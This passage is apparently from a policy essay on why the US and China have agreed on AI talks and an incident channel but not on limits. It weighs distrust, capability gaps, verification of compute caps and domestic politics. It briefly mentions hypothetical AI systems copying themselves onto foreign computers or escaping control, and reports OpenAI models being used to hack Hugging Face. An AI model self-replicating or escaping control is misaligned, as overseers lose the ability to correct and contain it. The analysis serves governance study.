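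4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 1/3.

The two governments now need only half as much trust to agree on a limit. I find this reply convincing, but it weakens the view it is meant to defend, because it implies that distrust prevents a limit only when neither side can catch the other cheating in time.

### What should come first

If distrust is the obstacle, the two governments would probably agree first on measures that do little harm when the other side cheats. That has been the order so far, with the dialogue and the incident channel coming before any limit. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that an alert system does not require the two sides to establish "strategic mutual trust" first, because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. But the American habit of starting with small steps would produce the same order, so this pattern doesn't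 show which explanation is right.

If this view is right, progress should also follow the state of the relationship. Beijing's suspension of arms control consultations in July 2024, over American arms sales to Taiwan, fits this prediction. The events of autumn 2026 fit it less well. The two governments announced the dialogue and the channel about two weeks after the distillation accusation, and Bessent reported the agreement on military AI within days of the new chip rule. But agreements that commit the governments to little also require little trust, so they could survive such disputes. A better test will be whether the two governments staff the incident channel and still answer it after the next round of chip rules and countermeasures.

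## The view that unequal capabilities rule out shared limits

Two governments that trusted each other completely could still fail to agree on a limit, because the same rule can hurt one of them much more than the other. The United States has most of the world's AI chips and about six times as many nuclear warheads as China. On this view, any limit either preserves those leads or shrinks them, so one side always has a reason to refuse.

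### How one rule can have two prices

Companies need a lot of computing power to train advanced AI models, and negotiators could write specific amounts of it into a treaty. Suppose the leading country has 100 units of computing power for AI, the follower has 20, and their governments are considering four proposals.

| Proposal | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 20 | 5 to 1, for good |
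| Both sides give up half | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1, for good |
| Equal cap of 50 | 50 | Up to 50 | None, once the follower has built up |
| General sentence on safe use | 100, free to grow | 20, free to grow | Whatever it would have been anyway |

The freeze makes the follower's second place permanent, though it looks fair because neither side gives anything up on the day it signs. Halving both sides' capacity can be even worse for the follower. If training a top model takes 15 units, the leader can still train three at once, while the follower can no longer train any.

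The equal cap has the opposite effect, because the leader must switch off half its chips while the follower may add 30 units, and the lead disappears. Raising the cap to 100 would only delay this, since the leader would have to stop growing while the follower could still grow fivefold. The general sentence changes none of these numbers, so neither side has a reason to refuse it.

A freeze favors the leader only if the leader's share of the combined total, now 83 percent, would otherwise fall. If, without a freeze, the leader doubled to 200 units while the follower quadrupled to 80, the leader's share would fall to 71 percent, so a freeze would protect it. If the leader instead quadrupled to 400 while the follower doubled to 40, the leader's share would rise to 91 percent, so a freeze would help the follower.

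So if both governments make the same forecast and care only about rank, a freeze can't leave both better off. It could benefit both if each were pessimistic about its own prospects, with the leader expecting the follower to catch up and the follower expecting to fall further behind. It could also benefit both if they feared the technology enough to accept a worse rank in exchange for safety.

### Chips, models and cyber ability in late 2026

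China is far behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centers for Epoch AI, a research group. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the data center has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

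Two building sites can't represent two countries, but computing power is also unequal at the national level. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That is a ratio of roughly seven to one, a wider gap than in the invented example. Epoch AI expects the gap in new production to be even wider, with Huawei's 2026 chips providing less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

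The gap between models looks much smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. For each open model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

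The lag is longer for cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

These figures differ partly because chips are only one input to a model's score. A company with few chips can use most of them to train one very good model, and it can learn from what its rivals publish or, through distillation, from their models' output. But it will still struggle to serve as many users or run as many experiments as they do. A country can therefore be severely short of chips even when its best model is only three months behind.

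The estimated lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may, deliberately or not, train their models on material close to the public questions.

The gap between open and closed models is also an imperfect measure of the gap between China and the United States. It leaves out Chinese models that nobody can download and anything that laboratories in either country have not released. China is ahead among open models. Raschka found that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier. China also has an advantage in electricity, and Tian and Wen report that its huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the AI gap (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026).

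### Nuclear warheads

The imbalance in nuclear weapons is older and easier to count, and it affects any rule about AI in nuclear forces. The 2024 figures below come from the RSIS commentary on the Geneva talks. For 2026, *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate for China, and *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives the estimate for the United States.

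| Estimated warheads | Early 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | About 500 | 620 |
| United States | 3,708 | About 3,700 |
| American warheads per Chinese warhead | 7.4 | 6.0 |

The growth may have been less steady than these figures suggest. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes the Pentagon's view that China's stockpile stayed "in the low 600s through 2024" as production slowed. Schneider thinks the Pentagon has a record of underestimating China's build-up. Either way, China's stockpile is still well short of the American total, and would remain so if it reached the more than 1,000 warheads that forecasters expect by 2030.

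### Why a leader refuses and a follower waits

A country that thinks its lead in AI keeps it safe will see an equal cap as a loss of security. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, illustrates this reasoning. It warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Someone who objects to those sales would be unlikely to accept a treaty that let China catch up while American companies stopped advancing.

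Washington also already restricts China's computing power through export controls, without limiting its own. A shared cap would have to offer Washington something export controls can't, such as reducing some danger that Chinese models pose. Trump would be hard to persuade, since he has been reluctant to add guardrails.

The follower's reasoning is clearest on nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arsenal of China*, a page on the website GlobalMilitary.net, reports that China refuses three-way arms control talks with the United States and Russia, citing the difference between its arsenal and theirs. A freeze would preserve that difference. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* reports that Tong Zhao, who described the two negotiating habits in 2011, has since argued that China built up its forces largely because it believed that looking weak was inviting American assertiveness. A government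 that thinks this way will want to wait and negotiate from a stronger position. But it may never decide that it is strong enough, and the leader has no reason to stop advancing in the meantime.

Neither government knows exactly how far apart their AI capabilities are. Published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). If officials take the high estimates seriously, the Americans will want a larger margin of safety and so resist a cap, while the Chinese may think China is about to catch up and so resist a freeze.

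Smuggling would also make it harder to set the baseline for a freeze. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power, though the true number could be less than half or more than twice that. Under a freeze, Beijing would have to either declare chips that Chinese companies had obtained in breach of American rules, or leave them out and accept a limit below its real holdings.

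### How well the view fits the record

Unequal capabilities give neither side much reason to refuse a hotline, because after a phone call about a runaway AI system, the leader still has 100 units and the follower 20. The incident channel and the military AI agreement that Bessent reported are both consistent with this. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne.

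Unequal capabilities are a weaker explanation for why China has left calls unanswered on its existing hotlines. Michael Green's explanation is that Beijing wants Washington to be nervous, which concerns leverage in a crisis rather than what a country would give up by accepting a limit.

A narrowing gap should make limits easier, because a freeze would then lock in a smaller disadvantage and an equal cap would take less away from the leader. The evidence on whether the gap has narrowed is mixed:

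- In general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026. But measured on the day of release, the lag of leading Chinese models has shrunk, from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, by Raschka's count.
- In cyber ability, the British government's AI Security Institute measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months for two more recent Chinese models, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's later figure is at the top of that newer range.
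- In computing power, the gap has widened. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that their share had fallen over time.

None of this has led to a limit on AI. The nuclear gap has narrowed a little since 2024, and China still refuses to negotiate over weapon numbers. Such small changes are a weak test of the view, but they show that it can explain a refusal at almost any size of gap. A country with a large lead sees no need for a deal, while one with a three-month lead fears that any pause will let its rival overtake it. Unless the view's defenders say how small the gap must be for a deal to be possible, no refusal can count as evidence against it.

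Chip forecasts are harder to reconcile with this view. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made memory, Epoch AI expects its output of computing power to stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. By the logic of the invented example, a follower with that outlook should welcome a freeze. Yet Beijing dismissed the American companies' call for a coordinated slowdown as fear-mongering. Chinese leaders may expect to do better than the forecast, or may judge their position by models instead of chips. They may also want AI in wide use soon, as Channing Lee suggested, in which case their ranking did not decide the matter.

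History also suggests that unequal capabilities do not always rule out shared limits, since negotiators have sometimes found ways to offset the inequality. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller battleship fleet than the United States or Britain, at a ratio of three to five, partly because both countries promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. But Japan resented the ratio, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The Soviet–American freeze of 1972 left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers, which the United States could accept because it had more warheads and more heavy bombers.

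Chips are Washington's obvious offer to Beijing in a similar trade, but the ones already available may have little value to Beijing. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the most advanced chip they can get a license for, while China tries to build its own, according to AsiaOne. Washington would probably have to offer more advanced chips, the ones it most wants to withhold.

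If unequal capabilities are the main obstacle, the two governments should be able to agree on procedural measures but not on substantive limits. The distrust view predicts much the same, so the incident channel can't show which view is right. A ban on something neither country has built yet would be a better test. Neither side would have to give up anything it has now, so unequal capabilities would be a much weaker reason to reject the ban, but a government that expected the other to cheat would still not agree to it.

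## The view that compliance could not be checked

In the 1970s Washington and Moscow could count each other's missile launchers from space, and in the assurance game that kind of check halved the trust needed for a limit. Some researchers think AI allows no such check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) says that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. If neither government can tell, a general statement is safer to sign than a concrete limit, because it contains nothing to check.

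Some commitments are much harder to check than others. Inspectors could probably check compliance with a cap on very large training runs. A ban on a type of research would be much harder to check, and a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons may be impossible to verify.

### A cap on large training runs

A cap on training compute would forbid anyone from training a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. To check compliance, an inspector would have to know where the AI chips are, where new ones are going and what all of them are doing.

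The obvious way to check compliance is to monitor chips. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), advanced AI requires them, and the computing power needed for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, so inspectors could in principle count chips at the factory.

Large data centers are visible too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest site that outsiders can find at about 10,000 H100-equivalent chips, which draw 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building, and satellites can spot it. At a site a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's.

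Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers. The program found every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below, though there were only four of those. Intelligence agencies may well do better. But the figure assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If a government were hiding sites, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

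Satellites could help a lot in enforcing a high cap on training runs, but very little in enforcing a low one. The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed, 10,000 of them would reach the lower limit in three days and the higher one in almost eight years. To break the higher limit within a year, a single site would need about 80,000 chips, roughly the estimated size of Huawei's data center at Horinger. Better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap.

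Nobody can see from outside a data center what its chips are doing. A power meter can't distinguish AI training from climate modeling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests checking records instead. The data center would keep a register of its jobs, inspectors would rerun some of them to confirm the entries, and the owner would show that the unaccounted chip time is too short for a banned run. For example, 10,000 chips have 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a run of 10²⁴ operations, which would take about 700,000.

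Most of the tools for looking inside are unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. The table combines some of these ratings with ratings from Scher and Thiergart and from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

| Method | What it would show | Readiness |
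|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit and count chips | Whether declared chips are where the owner says | Usable now, but intrusive |
| Chips answer signals from trusted servers, and the delay is timed | Roughly where a chip is | New, and not intrusive |
| Software infers the type of job from power and network use | Whether chips are training a model | 95 percent accurate in cooperative tests, unproven against a government that wants to mislead it |
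| Inspectors rerun declared jobs | Whether the register is true | Needs a data center that both sides trust |
| Chips count their own operations | How much computing took place | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to become widespread |

If chipmakers started work on the last method now, it would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six layers of checks, some inside chips, some in devices attached to chips and some that depend on people. The layers are largely independent, so a violator would have to get past all six. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies.

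Scher and Thiergart think that governments could verify many agreements soon if they were willing to allow physical inspections, but they admit that most of the other methods need years of research. That admission is more believable because they wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence and so has good reason to hope that verification works.

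### A ban on a type of research

A ban on research gives inspectors much less to look at. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites a study of the new techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those techniques with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Satellites struggle to find even 1,000 chips, so they could not find a group of eight.

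Some of the work would still leave traces. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger machines to test them. There are also few such researchers, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide by Scher's estimate. Scher lists 28 methods, and several of those ready for use involve people, such as rewards for whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work. The American financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and Scher suggests something similar for AI, perhaps with asylum for the whistleblower's family. A whistleblower in China would surely take a much bigger risk than one at an American bank.

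Scher favors having AI read known AI companies' code and report only violations, so that human inspectors don't see trade secrets. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the AI read all the relevant code and that nobody had fooled it. AI also makes secret projects harder to detect, because once it can do most of the research, fewer people will be involved who could report them.

A ban could work without perfect checks, because most companies and researchers obey the law. Scher guesses, explicitly as speculation, that work on advanced AI would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. But the US and Chinese governments would each worry most about a secret project run by the other, which a domestic law does little to deter.

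### Human control over nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country can observe the other's missile silos, submarines in port and missile tests from outside, but not the software the other uses to interpret a radar signal or advise a president. Lin (2025) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". On-site inspections would add little, because inspectors would have to read the code actually running and work out what it was for.

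Even complete access to the code wouldn't show whether a state was complying. Lin imagines a system in which software processes all the data from satellites and radars and gives the national leader a confident recommendation. The leader then decides, so a human is still "in the loop". But the leader knows only what the software has reported, and people tend to defer to computers. An inspector would have to find out what other information the leader receives, who is allowed to contradict the software and how many minutes they have.

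In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, causing a false alarm that looked like a real attack. Lin argues that an AI system responsible for combining the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real. Recognizing the mistake took someone who could look beyond the sensor data. An inspector who visited when there was no alarm could confirm that such people were on duty, but not that a president would listen to them during one.

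Inspectors would also need a rule to check against. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* divides the American system into five functions: managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing forces. The Biden–Xi pledge mentions only decision-making. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that governments had not defined which actions must stay in human hands. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, the major nuclear powers had no agreed definitions and were not discussing how to enforce the human-in-the-loop principle.

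Even if negotiators agreed on the missing definitions, they would still be unable to see each other's software. Rules about behavior would be easier to check. For example, a promise not to send drones against the other side's warning radars would need no inspectors, because the other side would notice a violation. Su and colleagues suggest such rules for a different reason: governments hoping for a strategic advantage are unlikely to accept outright bans on capabilities. They model these rules on the 1972 agreement on naval incidents and a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities.

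### Why governments refuse inspectors

A government can usually prove that it is keeping an arms control agreement by giving inspectors enough access to its territory. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments seldom do this because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that an opponent could exploit.

In their model, one state could secretly acquire a weapon and another state watches it. Let *t* be the chance that the watcher catches an attempt in any one period, and *q* the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. Ignoring the discount for future gains, the first state will keep its promise if

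(*q* + *t*(1 − *q*)) × *S* ≥ *qG* − *k*.

*S* is the benefit of the deal, which the state loses if it is caught or if it succeeds and the new weapon becomes known. *G* is what it gains from the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 40, *k* is 2 and *q* is 0.2. The right side is then 6 and the left side is 2 + 8*t*, so *t* must be at least 0.5, which means the watcher has to catch at least half of all attempts.

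Greater openness also reveals more of the watched state's weaknesses. Past some point, the watcher would gain more by using that knowledge to attack or to build up its own forces than by keeping the deal. If that point is *t* = 0.4, the watched state won't open up as far as 0.5, and there is no deal, even though both states would have been better off with one. If a less revealing method of inspection raises the point to 0.6, any level of openness between 0.5 and 0.6 will work.

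Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could track without inspections. They didn't limit armies or air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of palaces and security offices, even though Iraq had given up its banned weapons programs by 1996. Inspectors there could have learned things that would help the United States, which was trying to overthrow his regime.

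The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that governments can sometimes find ways to check compliance. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The two sides settled for more limited inspections and for instruments that revealed little except whether a missile was of a banned type. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes one such instrument, which distinguished missiles by the neutrons they gave off, and points out that there is no comparable physical measurement for AI.

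In data centers, the trade-off is awkward but perhaps manageable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to chips. The paper acknowledges that this might leak sensitive information. American companies would fear exposing their models and training methods, especially since Washington has accused Chinese companies of copying them. Beijing might have the same worry that Britain once had. From an exact count of Chinese chips, Washington would learn how well its export controls were working and how many smuggled chips had got through.

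Civilian companies own most data centers. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer there than in weapons factories because such places contain fewer military secrets. Chips that reported only how many operations they had performed would make inspections safer still. But those chips are years away, and the methods ready now are the most intrusive. For the next several years, this is the best argument that the difficulty of verification is an obstacle to a cap.

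In nuclear command systems, it is hard to think of any level of access for inspectors that would satisfy one side without alarming the other. An inspector who learned enough to judge whether humans were in control would also learn how warnings reach the president, how long a decision takes and which communication links carry the order. An enemy could use that information to cut the president off from the missiles. China would have more reason to worry than the United States, since it has far fewer warheads to retaliate with.

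### Why this doesn't explain missing procedures

A hotline needs no inspectors, because a caller knows whether anyone answered. An exchange of methods for testing AI models doesn't need them either, since each side can try the other's tests on its own models. Verification problems therefore can't explain why the two governments took until September 2026 to agree on an incident channel, or why the Chinese military didn't take the American call in 2023. They better explain why the two governments haven't agreed on limits.

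A defender of the view could reply that even a duty to warn requires some checking. If Beijing reports nothing for a year, Washington can't tell whether there were no incidents or Beijing didn't report them. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a serious incident in China in any year, and a 50 percent chance that Beijing would report it. After a year without a report, there would still be about an 11 percent chance that an incident had occurred. To reduce that uncertainty, Washington would need whistleblowers, intelligence or some agreed right to ask questions.

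This is a fair point about how useful the channel will be, but a weak reason to refuse one. A government that receives no warning is usually no worse off than it would be without the channel, as long as it doesn't treat silence as proof of safety. Some incidents would also be hard to hide. For example, if an AI system copied itself onto computers in other countries, people there might notice.

A bigger problem for this view is that governments have accepted limits they could not check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but set up no inspections, and the United States, the Soviet Union and later China all joined it. The Soviet Union then ran a huge secret weapons program, which is a good reason for caution, but the treaty still shows that governments will sometimes sign without inspections. In a later book on arms control between adversaries, Vaynman finds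 that some rivals make lightly monitored agreements when domestic politics makes the future uncertain, particularly if they have relied on informal understandings before.

There is also little sign that the AI talks got far enough for verification to matter. Beijing and Trump both rejected the American companies' proposed slowdown for reasons other than verification. The evidence for this view would be much stronger if the two governments had agreed on a cap and then quarreled over inspectors.

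### Which limits should come first

If verification is the main obstacle, Washington and Beijing are likely to agree first on procedures, and then on limits that satellites and chip counts can largely check. They would probably accept a high cap on training runs before a ban on research, and both before any detailed rule about software in nuclear command. Limits should also become easier to agree on as verification tools improve. Those tools may first be used to enforce export controls, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends this use as a trial for later agreements. However, Beijing may not trust devices that Washington developed to keep chips out of China.

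Ansari warns that the supply of advanced chips will not stay so concentrated forever, and that developing verification tools could take about as long as the opportunity lasts. If the tools are ready in time and the two governments still show no interest in a cap, something other than the difficulty of verification must be stopping them.

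## The view that leaders gain more at home from words than from limits

A president who negotiates with a foreign government also has to satisfy people at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) called this a two-level game in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*. The negotiator faces the other government at one table and legislators, departments, interest groups and political advisers at the other, any of whom may be able to wreck a deal. Putnam calls the deals that a country's domestic actors would accept its "win-set". The two governments can agree only on a deal that lies in both win-sets.

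Domestic actors can block a deal without a vote, so the theory can apply to China as well as to democracies. Japan's military, for example, had a special role in approving a naval treaty in 1930. Domestic actors may not even need to act, because negotiators who expect a refusal at home tend not to propose the deal.

### Four proposals and one survivor

Suppose two presidents discuss AI systems that copy themselves onto other people's computers. They have four proposals, each more demanding than the one before.

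| Proposal | American domestic actors | Chinese domestic actors |
|---|---|---|
| General statement | Accept | Accept |
| Contact channel | Accept | Refuse, because security officials don't want to answer foreigners' questions during an accident |
| Duty to notify within 24 hours | Refuse, because companies don't want to reveal their failures | Refuse, for the same reason as the channel |
| Inspected limit on training | Refuse, because Congress won't let Chinese inspectors into American data centers | Refuse, because the security services won't let American ones in |

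The American president could win enough support at home for either the statement or the channel, but the Chinese president could win it only for the statement. Even if both presidents privately want the duty to notify, they will still agree only to the statement.

If an accident frightened Americans so badly that Congress would accept all four proposals, the outcome would be the same, because the Chinese actors would still accept only the statement. If Chinese security officials accepted the channel instead, the two governments could agree on it the next day.

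The presidents could also offer the channel together with a supply of advanced chips. Chinese officials who want the chips might then overrule the security officials, but the American actors would have to accept the chip sales.

The real governments got as far as the channel in September 2026, so the example fits the earlier years better. The next step would be something like the duty to notify. Bessent has said future talks could cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

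### Who could block a deal in Washington

The most obvious obstacle is President Trump. On September 24, 2026, the morning of his summit with Xi, he posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that things should stay as they were, and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) explained that this meant the Department of Justice. Prosecutors usually act after someone has broken a law, so this guardrail would not restrict what a company may build. Trump said he wanted to avoid new guardrails to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

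That same week, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. This proposal may be fairly consistent with the administration's public posture, because a notification channel restricts no American company, so Trump could approve one and still oppose guardrails. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, instead saw it as a sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy weren't fully consistent.

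Congress is split over limits on AI. Seventeen senators, all Democrats, asked Trump to seek common testing rules with China and to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) called for a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a House group led by one Democrat and one Republican, asked only for coordination on testing and incident reports. A treaty needs 67 Senate votes, far more than those 17. A president can avoid that vote by signing an executive agreement, but a later president could drop it more easily than a treaty. A joint statement also needs no vote, which suited Biden when he agreed to one on nuclear weapons two months before leaving office.

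The two parties agree much more about chips. A House committee voted 42–0 in March 2026 for a bill to make exporters track the location of advanced chips, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Before the September summit, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls". Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress should set the policy by law instead of leaving it to talks with China. Congress would therefore most resent looser chip controls, which are the most obvious concession Washington could offer in return for a limit on AI.

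The Treasury and Commerce departments have quarreled over chips too. Their dispute concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that denies critics' accusations of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bessent pressed Lutnick at a White House meeting in November 2026 to explain why Commerce had not put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. Commerce said the conversation never happened. But Catalini and Rugaber (2026) reported in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* that Bessent then complained on television that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had favored the restriction for months, and that Commerce "has the pen".

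Lutnick reportedly feared a trade war. Trump said that one of the two aides, Bessent and Lutnick, "wants to be friendly with China" and the other wanted a "blowup", and that he understood both sides, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent played down the quarrel, telling an interviewer that everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions, AsiaOne reported.

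This episode shows that one department can delay a policy that several others want, without any vote. The dispute was about chips, so it doesn't show that either department would block a limit on AI. But it suggests that trading chips for AI limits would be awkward to arrange, because the AI talks are run by Bessent, who wants tighter chip controls, and not by the department more inclined to spare Beijing.

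The military sided with the Treasury on Megaspeed, but little public evidence shows which shared limits on AI it would accept. The agreement that Bessent reported from Shenzhen would place few limits on it. By his account, a human must be involved before either side launches a "major military operation", so commanders who wanted to use AI in smaller operations would have no reason to object.

AI companies are divided. The day before the Washington summit, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. Amodei wanted governments to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then work out how to verify each other's promises and build a global alert system. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg took a different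 position. Roytburg points out that a few well-funded companies could most easily afford heavy testing and verification.

OpenAI also belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobby group that opposed the chip-tracking bill. Roll Call reported that the council and other industry groups wrote to congressional leaders that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology was harmful. OpenAI may still sincerely want a treaty, even though the council opposed a tool that a treaty might need.

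### Who could block a deal in Beijing

Outsiders know much less about the equivalent arguments in China, where ministers don't criticize each other in public. The evidence is mostly official statements, in which each ministry says what it wants people to hear. The following account of their motives is therefore partly guesswork.

In China, the Communist Party leadership makes the final decision. Xi said at the White House that AI should be "always under human control", and one of his main requests that week was for looser chip controls, according to Roytburg. If he accepted a limit on AI while the chip controls stayed in place, he would have little to show for the concession. The Party also cares about political security and rapid adoption of AI, and it can pursue both without American help.

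The Foreign Ministry benefits from the talks themselves. Its spokesperson, Guo, called the dialogue an "important pathway" and linked it to a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", The Express Tribune reported. The Commerce Ministry announces the results of the trade consultations and threatens retaliation over American chip rules. It would presumably want to tie any AI limit to those rules.

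The industry ministry has an obvious interest in faster growth, and the security services in keeping foreigners out of data centers. Neither needs to oppose a statement about human control. But there is no good public evidence on whether either has ever discussed a shared limit with the Foreign Ministry or blocked one.

Chinese AI companies can't openly campaign against their government as American ones can, but their interests still matter to Beijing, which relies on them to reduce its dependence on American technology. Many of them release open-weight models, so a shared rule against releasing powerful ones would seriously harm them. Clément Delangue, the head of the American AI company Hugging Face, gave them useful publicity at the Security Council when he described how his company had responded to being hacked by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026. He said that safeguards on closed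 American models had stopped Hugging Face from using them to defend itself, so it had used an open Chinese model instead.

### What Beijing gains from words

Beijing wants other countries to see it as the responsible AI power. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Xi's remark about human control closely matched what several speakers had told the Security Council the day before. Because Trump was refusing new guardrails that week, the remark was enough to make Xi look like the more careful leader.

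This reputation is useful. Pakistan, a founding member of the new organization, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Beijing makes the same argument against export controls, and it sounds better coming from a developing country than from China.

Talks with Washington also let Beijing present itself as an equal. A formal dialogue gives both governments the same standing, whatever their shares of the world's chips, and a state visit lets the leadership show the Chinese public that an American president treats China as a peer. Beijing gets most of these benefits on the day of the announcement. A limit might add a little prestige, but it would also burden China every year, and China would risk being caught breaking it.

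American leaders also benefit from words. Bessent counted the agreement on human involvement among the major achievements of Trump's Asian trip, AsiaOne reported, although neither government had to change anything that week.

### Why domestic opposition didn't stop trade deals

Domestic opposition does not seem to be enough on its own to stop concrete measures. Trade deals usually have loud opponents too, but the same two presidents agreed on Chinese purchases of American farm goods and on a process for cutting tariffs.

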